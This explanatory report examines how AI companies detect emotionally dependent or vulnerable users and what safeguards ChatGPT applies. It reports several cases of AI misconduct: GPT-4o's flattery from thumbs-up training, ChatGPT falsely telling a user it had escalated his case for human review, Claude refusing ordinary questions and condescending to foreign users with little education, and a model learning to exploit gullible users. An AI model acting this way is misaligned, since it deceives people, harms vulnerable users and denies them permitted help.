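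### Detecting emotion without reading the messages

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, a set of 25 classifiers. Each classifier is a question about a conversation that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The model first answers five broad questions about loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence on the chatbot. If it answers yes to any of these, it goes on to related narrower questions, such as whether the user is expressing affection or whether ChatGPT has used a pet name like "honey". The researchers call such signs *affective cues*.

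Nobody read the conversations for this study. Software analyzed them and kept only its answers, which it linked to each user's account so that the researchers could follow people over time. This keeps the messages private from staff but creates a record of how lonely or needy each user seems. An assistant would need a similar record to treat emotionally dependent users differently.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which announced the two studies, reports an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The paper describes about 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations, so the 40 million figure probably counts classifications rather than conversations.

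Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. They think the results are good enough to describe overall patterns, but not to describe individual conversations precisely. A company that wanted to change how ChatGPT treats a particular person would need better evidence.

### A few very emotional users

The researchers focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They included anyone who was among the 1,000 heaviest users on any day of the study, which gave them about 6,000 people who spoke mainly English. For most cues, most of these people showed the cue in less than 1 per cent of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

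A small group therefore accounts for a disproportionate share of the emotion. This seems to favour protecting only that group, but heavy use alone is a poor way to identify its members. If OpenAI had treated all 6,000 heavy users as at risk, then for a typical cue it would have included roughly 5,400 people who seldom showed that cue.

Searching the messages for cues would narrow the group, but it would not show which users were harmed. The divorced woman who talks to an assistant every night would trigger the loneliness classifier whether those conversations encouraged her to return her sister's calls or gave her a reason not to. Phang and colleagues found that people who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, so the classifiers did reflect something about how users felt, but they did not measure whether those users were worse off.

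A change over time might be a better warning sign. For most heavy users with at least 14 days of conversations, the share of emotional conversations stayed steady or fell, but for a few it rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives had caused the rise.

### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

In the second study, a randomised trial, researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters (such as a treasured memory), impersonal ones (such as budgeting) or whatever they liked.

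Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and *problematic use*, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of life. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

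On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but socialised less. Since they all used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

Phang and colleagues report that people assigned either voice version of the chatbot were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people assigned the text version, after adjustment for time spent using it. People assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

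However, adjusting for time weakens the benefit of random assignment, because participants chose how long to chat after they knew which version they had. Someone who talks to a dull voice for an hour a day may be needier than someone who talks to a charming one for as long, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the trial, and its revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

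The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that a cooler voice protects people. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth affected attachment, but they altered the model itself, whereas this trial only gave ChatGPT different instructions about its personality. Kirk and colleagues also asked how people felt about conversations ending, and those feelings may change before dependence does.

### Heavy use as cause or symptom

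The clearest differences were between heavy and light users of ChatGPT. By the end of the trial, the tenth of participants who used it most were socialising less, were more dependent on it and showed more problematic use.

The link is too weak to identify individuals. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was -0.22. If both followed a bell curve, flagging the heaviest 100 users out of 1,000 would catch about 18 of the 100 people whose socialising fell most, compared with 10 by chance. (Time spent was in fact very uneven, so this is only a rough guide.)

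The researchers also did not randomise how much time people spent with the chatbot. People who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of -0.09. Someone whose best friend moves away in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people without either causing the other. A daily limit would help that person only if the chatting itself caused some of the harm.

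OpenAI also reports worse outcomes among people who become attached more easily in relationships, and among those who thought the AI could be a friend in their personal life. Fang and colleagues found worse outcomes among people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it. Trust also predicted who followed wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so it may contribute to both problems. But these are correlations, and people may also come to trust a chatbot because they depend on it.

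Participants who started with high dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This is weak evidence for giving such people a warmer voice, because it comes from a subgroup in a trial whose main comparisons were uncertain, but it is a reason to test a cooler style on dependent users before imposing it on them.

### Motives and habits over a year

Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment on social and emotional AI use. That experiment had found no rise in dependence.

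Of nine characteristics, including loneliness, impulsivity, mental health and earlier AI use, only age reliably predicted problematic use a year later, though the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed modest effects. People's motives for using AI, such as escape, company, entertainment or practical help, predicted problematic use better. This link was explained mainly by people using AI to manage their feelings, and much less by how often they used it.

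This finding may partly reflect overlap between the questions. The problematic-use scale covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage feelings. The researchers also asked about emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't show which came first. Even so, asking what someone uses an assistant for seems a better start than counting the hours they spend on it.

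In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later. Continued heavy engagement was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link.

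This agrees with the OpenAI and MIT finding on socialising, but it has the same weakness. The second survey measured both chatbot use and time with other people, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they had nobody to see.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They blocked more than thirty assistants. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. It also led people to see more of others in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

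When people stopped using AI, loneliness did not fall more among those who had used it for more hours a day. If long hours made people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. This makes it more likely that heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial was partly a symptom of loneliness. People who had held a ChatGPT account longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of their routines.

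Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that when they didn't have it, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Someone who uses an assistant's answer in a letter might otherwise have asked a neighbour, who might have been glad of the company. A classifier that looks for emotional messages would miss this loss of contact, so although an assistant could occasionally suggest asking a person, it would have to do so for everyone.

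*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites a longitudinal OpenAI study in which a month of ordinary conversation, with no prompt to discuss feelings, made people more inclined to seek emotional support from AI. The paper recommends that companies warn all new users about this effect.

Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, not dependence, in their experiment and found no significant effect on problematic use. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week. People who couldn't bear to stop probably didn't sign up, so the study leaves out some of the people targeted protection is meant to help.

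### Vulnerable users in Claude conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for such people in ordinary use by having Claude rate about 1.5 million conversations that users had with it during one week in December 2025. The table shows the approximate rates from Anthropic's own account of the study. "Dependence" covers needing the assistant to get through the day, for comfort or for decisions. "Reality distortion" means the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion.

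| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User vulnerability** | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| **Attachment to the AI** | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| **Dependence** | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| **Potential for reality distortion** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |

These are shares of conversations, not of people. Suppose every user has 50 conversations a month. If the same few people show severe dependence in every conversation, 1 user in 2,500 is affected. If each affected person shows it in only one conversation a month, 1 user in 50 is affected. Each conversation was assessed separately, so the results can't distinguish these cases. A safeguard that also assessed each conversation separately would miss dependence that builds up over weeks.

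The ratings also contain errors. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this means that "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". One classifier was meant to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but the second most common pattern in the conversations it flagged was users making Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. If Claude had responded to every flag by urging the user to rely on their own judgement, that advice would have been wrong for many of these users.

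Even when a user is correctly flagged as dependent, how the assistant should respond also depends on what other support the user has. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other support had collapsed, because friends and family were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the other users had some support, but with gaps. Suggesting that a user call her sister helps only if she has a sister who will answer. If she doesn't, a colder assistant may leave her with even less support.

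In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them also gave higher ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, but this is unsurprising because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret.

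People who rate conversations may not be typical, and the study doesn't report separate ratings for dependent users. But the results are a reason not to rely on users' approval to decide who needs protection. They also suggest a problem with letting users choose their own settings, since someone who enjoys hearing Claude confirm a false belief has little reason to choose a version that would question it.

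## ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress and the complaints against them

In April 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the resulting model flattered people. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Since then it has added several safeguards for users in distress or very attached to ChatGPT. Some adults say these measures patronise them, and others say OpenAI has taken away a companion.

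### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the last stage of training, in which a scoring system rates the model's replies and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had limited flattery.

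Some expert testers had warned that the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the standard test results were good, though none of the tests tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI rewrote the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

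The sycophancy in GPT‑4o came from the model itself and reached every user, so a detector for vulnerable users would have been the wrong fix. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training and a choice of personalities, saying that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

### A million words with Allan Brooks

The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no record of mental illness, became delusional after asking ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi in May 2025. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. His main problem was that he believed false claims, though ChatGPT's flattery helped build his trust.

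In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who once led safety work at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. According to Axios, he found that the tools should have flagged over 80 per cent of them for excessive validation, unwavering agreement or telling Brooks how unique he was.

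Adler ran these checks afterwards, so they don't show that OpenAI was running them on Brooks's conversations at the time. The figure would also mean less if the same tools flagged a large share of ordinary chats. But Adler applied the tools to ChatGPT's messages, not Brooks's, and a company can check its own product for unwavering agreement without guessing at a user's state of mind.

A flag also has to reach a person or system that can act on it. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for human review and that his distress had automatically set off a critical flag. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and has no access to whether automatic checks have flagged a conversation. Those checks could therefore have flagged every message for a month without changing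 how the model replied.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff. They told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and how to manage its stored memories. When he replied that he was reporting serious psychological harm, he got a generic message about chatbots making things up and advice to press thumbs-down on bad answers. He sent more details and files of excerpts, but nobody engaged with them.

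### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and brings it back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the new model as less sycophantic and less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. In mental health emergencies, it gave over 25 per cent fewer replies than GPT-4o that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The switch in effect protected all users, without OpenAI having to identify those at risk.

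Many of those users did not want the change. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed it within 24 hours after paying customers objected. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model* reports that users described the chatbot as more than a tool in over 33 per cent of the posts and talked about it as a companion in 22 per cent.

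People who post in protest are not typical users, and calling a chatbot a companion doesn't make someone emotionally dependent on it. Still, the protests showed that people who have bonded with a model lose the most when it is removed, and they include some of those the change is most likely to protect.

### Changing the model in mid-conversation

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that a *router*, a program that picks which model answers, would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model. This would happen whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found that they follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

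Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the first tests in a post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog. The system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It chose a model separately for each message, any switch was temporary, and users could find out which model was active by asking.

The Decoder pointed out that this went well beyond acute distress. A Washington Post analysis, which Axios cites, found that around 10 per cent of ChatGPT conversations seem to be about emotions. OpenAI did not say how many of these would trigger a switch.

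Suppose the divorced woman who talks to an assistant every night had chosen GPT-4o for its affectionate tone. If she wrote at midnight that her flat felt empty, the router might send that message to another model, then return her to GPT-4o when she asked about a recipe. She would notice the tone change when she was saddest, and she would learn why only if she asked which model had answered.

Paying users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow." It also reported that users could not turn the routing off and could not easily tell when a switch happened. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user on OpenAI's own forum complained that the replacement was more limited and disrupted ongoing work, and asked for a way to opt out.

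Turley replied that ChatGPT already sent hard questions to reasoning models in the same way, and that the aim was always to answer in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who asks a hard maths question presumably wants the model that is best at maths, whereas these users had deliberately picked a model for its manner and got another one because of what they wrote.

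According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October the router began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to handle distress as well as its reasoning model did. People already using GPT-5 Instant would therefore get the safer reply without being switched to another model. Most of the protection was now in a model anyone could use instead of in the router, and the remaining conflict was with people who preferred an older model.

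### The October 2025 estimates

On 27 October OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble, and the effects of the new training. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, or by analysing or rating ChatGPT's replies. In the table, *psychosis* means losing touch with reality, and *mania* means abnormally high energy and mood.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Possible suicidal planning or intent | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT |
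|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of weekly users** | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| **Share of messages** | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| **Fall in undesired replies in ordinary use** | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| **Fall in undesired replies, as judged by clinicians** | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| **Automated test score, before and after** | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

Some users fall into more than one category. The measures of improvement also use different comparisons. OpenAI compared replies in ordinary use with those of the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on especially difficult conversations.

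The automated scores probably overstate the update's improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the old model's low scores. The clinicians' figures show a smaller improvement, and they are relative. For every 100 undesired replies that GPT-4o gave to emotionally reliant users, the new model gave 58.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Random verdicts would agree half the time, so this is roughly halfway between chance and full agreement, or less if most replies got the same verdict. A score of 97 per cent shows that the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, but with this much disagreement, some clinicians would still object to replies that pass.

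OpenAI's example of emotional reliance is a user who prefers talking to AIs over real people. In the sample reply, the model thanks the user, says it wants to add to the good things people give and not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply changes in content but stays warm, whereas some proposals call for a colder assistant.

All these figures describe ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether users became less attached to it or saw more of their friends. They also cover only a small part of what people discuss with it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most tests in this field have focused on emergencies. It offers a wider set of realistic conversations, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

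### One right flag in eight

Heightened attachment is rare enough to cause trouble for any detector. Of a million weekly users, 0.15 per cent, or 1,500, are affected. Assume that a detector finds 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. (OpenAI did not publish these accuracy figures; they are assumptions for the sake of the example.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
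| **Affected** | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| **Not affected** | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| **Total** | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags, about one in eight, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one unaffected user in 700. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and at that scale the assumed detector would produce about 10 million false flags a week.

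If the detector ran every week and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag 41 per cent of unaffected users at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably keep wrongly flagging the same people, such as novelists who write sad dialogue or people who like to talk through their feelings.

The 0.15 per cent estimate is uncertain for the same reason. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one unaffected user in 1,000, about two-thirds of the people in that estimate would be false positives. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

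The harm from a false flag depends on how ChatGPT responds to it. If ChatGPT adds a sentence about the value of friends, seven false flags for each correct one may be tolerable. Moving seven people to a model they didn't choose is harder to justify, and alerting seven families unnecessarily would be much worse.

### Letting users choose the warmth

OpenAI also gave users more control over tone. It added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles in November 2025 and separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting on 19 December, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports. By then users could also choose Friendly, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical styles, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*.

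Each of the separate settings can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that less warmth should mean a more neutral tone in an answer of the same length and completeness. This is almost exactly a style adjustment, and users make it themselves.

OpenAI's sample answers in warm and neutral styles differ in content as well as tone. Asked for tips on preparing for a job interview, the warm version begins "You've got this" and recommends preparing strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The neutral version also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. These are only illustrations, but someone who followed the warm version might not check where the interview is.

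An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in a model, and that the company can train and test them separately. Shi and colleagues' experiments somewhat support this, because models lost less honesty when their warmth depended on the subject. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth alone raised error rates, so OpenAI has to show that the separation works for each new model and setting.

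Users who complain about ChatGPT's manner can change it with these settings. The settings don't limit how attached users become, because a user who is already dependent can set the warmth to More.

### Adults in teen mode

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether each account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, which include how long the account has existed, the hours it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user has given. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it chooses the safer version of ChatGPT.

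When its system classifies an account as a teenager's, OpenAI moves it to what it now calls ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits several kinds of content, including graphic violence, romantic and sexual role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. The change can happen even after someone has used the adult version for years. The system could misclassify a father who uses ChatGPT to help with homework every afternoon and asks about video games at weekends.

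OpenAI tells users by email and with a prompt in ChatGPT when it moves them out of the adult version. An adult can reverse the change by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Persona deletes the images within seven days and doesn't share them with OpenAI. People can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

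According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, many adults objected less to the extra step than to being misread by a chatbot and then having to hand over more personal details to correct it. OpenAI replies that age prediction lets it "treat adults like adults", because it can restrict teenagers without restricting everyone. It admits that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many adults are misread.

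Teenagers may not be getting much benefit from these safeguards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched the teen version that August. The teen version refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, the parent received no alert. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

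### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Small (2026) reported in *Entrepreneur* that over 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Small also notes that OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits that specifically mention the model.

OpenAI (2026) replied two weeks before it removed GPT-4o. It had restored the model the previous summer because some subscribers wanted time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. It had since improved the personality of newer models and added the warmth settings, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some people. It also promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", conceding part of the complaint about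 being patronised.

The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates users' attachment to GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the figure covers all users, most of them could not have chosen it. Even 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day.

A warmth setting is a reasonable substitute for users who liked GPT-4o's tone. It can't do much for the woman who lost Barry, because she was attached to a particular character. OpenAI did at least give two weeks' notice this time.

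### What is in force in December 2026

OpenAI added two more safeguards in May 2026, both for emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. If automated monitoring finds signs of serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send an alert. The alert gives the general reason but includes nothing from the chat.

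Human reviewers catch false alarms before OpenAI alerts anyone's family, and the company aims to finish each review within an hour. It would be hard to extend this review to millions of flags for emotional attachment. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they already read.

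The other addition is the *safety summary*, a short note about worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT uses these notes only when they are relevant to a serious risk, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

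The summaries connect detection to the reply, a link that was missing in Brooks's case. But they cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not have helped Brooks, who thought he was saving the world. They also don't track growing dependence.

The routing is probably still in force, but its status is less clear. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers to slower reasoning, but its *ChatGPT release notes* keep an exception for safety. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still included a sentence about that exception in October. By November OpenAI had removed the sentence, though it did not say there that switching had ended. OpenAI has retired the GPT-5 models that it originally switched people to, and these pages don't name a replacement.

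The table lists the measures that apply to adults.

| | What triggers it | What changes | Is the user told? | How an adult can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained replies** | Signs of distress, delusion or emotional reliance in the conversation | ChatGPT calms the user, avoids confirming delusions and suggests other people or professional help | Only through the reply itself | OpenAI describes no opt-out |
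| **Routing** | Sensitive or emotional messages | A different model replies | Only on asking, under the 2025 rules | No opt-out at launch, and OpenAI's model help pages describe none |
| **Safety summaries** | Earlier signs of self-harm or harm to others | More caution in later conversations | OpenAI describes no notice | OpenAI describes no way to see or correct them |
| **Age prediction** | Account history, hours, topics and patterns of use | Teen version, with limits on content and role play | By email and in ChatGPT | Selfie or identity document; objection by email |
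| **Trusted Contact** | Signs of serious self-harm risk, for users who signed up | A friend or relative may get an alert | Yes, beforehand | Remove the contact at any time |
| **Break reminders** | Long sessions | A suggestion to pause | Yes, the reminder is visible | OpenAI describes no opt-out |
| **Personality settings** | The user's own choice | Style, warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting | Yes | Change the setting |

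An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a passport, but no document proves that a person isn't too attached to a chatbot. If the system classified the divorced woman as too attached, she would have to find out before she could dispute it. Then either someone at OpenAI would have to read her conversations or the company would have to take her word for it.

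## What models do when they know a user is vulnerable

Correctly identifying a vulnerable user protects that person only if the model then treats them better. Experiments on whether models do this have had mixed results. In one, models gave safer advice when they knew more about the user. In another, some models gave worse answers to users who said they had little education. In a third, a model learned to recognise gullible users and encourage their worst impulses, while giving everyone else sound advice.

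### Safe advice for the wrong person

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) argues for using personal information. The researchers used Reddit posts to produce 48 general questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without going to a gym. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without any information about who was asking.

People who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients who might ask such questions. They described each client with 14 facts, including age, income, debts, health and friends. The most vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, illness and isolation. For each of eight themes, the researchers kept three profiles each of low, medium and high vulnerability.

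OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer gave adequate warnings. It rated each answer twice, once with no information about the user and once with a client's profile. The table shows the average scores across the three models.

| | Judge knew nothing about the user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
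|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| **Health** | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The advice is the same in every column. A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe", so a test that doesn't account for who is asking would pass answers that could harm the most vulnerable people.

One invented client, Aisha, is 17 and has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to the question about losing weight tells her to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat less than she burns. These habits could trigger a relapse. The answer advises people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

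The paper's other example is less convincing. James earns $18,000 a year from irregular work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object to the advice to put the money in a savings account while he decides, because it would earn about 4 per cent while his debt costs over 20. On $3,500, the difference is about $47 a month, and the same answer later recommends paying off expensive debt. A bigger problem is that the answer first recommends an emergency fund of six to twelve months' expenses for people with variable incomes, which could use up the whole inheritance.

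The size of the drop in the table is also uncertain. The researchers did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. And when o3 had a user's profile, its instructions allowed it to score advice to highly vulnerable users one point lower than the normal scoring rules suggested, and advice to users with low vulnerability one point higher. As much as half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions rather than the advice. But Aisha's case shows that the problem is real.

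### What users would reveal themselves

Real users often mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts in two ways. Professionals ranked the facts by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular AI users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

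This raised the safety scores of answers for the most vulnerable clients from about 3 to nearly 4. With the five facts that professionals ranked highest, the gap between the judge's scores with and without the profile fell from about 1.8 points to 0.8 for answers about money and from about 2.1 to 1.4 for those about health.

On average, the users' and professionals' top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. The results were about the same with either list, so the users' choice of facts doesn't explain the remaining gap. One likely reason for the gap is that the models were given at most five facts, while the judge had all 14. Another is that the judge was allowed to take a point off for highly vulnerable users, which could account for most of the gap even if the advice had been as good as possible.

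People may also reveal less in practice than they say they would. Both groups ranked health near the top for questions about diet, but a girl who wants to start losing weight again has a reason not to mention her anorexia.

Knowing about Aisha's illness should change the assistant's advice, not just its style. A colder or more hesitant answer that still told her to weigh herself would be just as dangerous. Even without a stored profile, an assistant could improve its answer by putting the warning about eating disorders before the instructions for every user. The answer to James ends by inviting him to mention any expensive debts, but asking about them at the start would have been more useful.

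### Worse answers for people with little education

Other facts about a user can make a model's answer worse even though they have no bearing on the right answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. One biography describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, writes in broken English and likes fishing and old cars.

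The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now well out of date. In their most careful comparison, they wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| | No biography | American, highly educated | American, little education | Iranian, highly educated | Iranian, little education |
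|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| **GPT-4** | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

When the user had little education, Claude did slightly worse for the American and far worse for the Iranian. GPT-4 hardly changed here, though it lost two to three points with another set of biographies of less educated people. Llama did much worse with any biography, even the highly educated American's, so its drop is weak evidence of an effect of education. But on the questions about misconceptions, Llama did better with these biographies than without one.

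Claude lost some points by refusing to answer. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9 per cent of the time for foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. It refused no more than about 4 per cent of the time for less educated Americans and highly educated foreigners, so the combination of being foreign and having little education seems to have mattered. It declined to tell some of these users on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, or which kind of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, although it answered both correctly for others.

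Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and judged 43.7 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. If the same share held for the foreign users with little education, they would have received such a reply to about 5 questions in 100.

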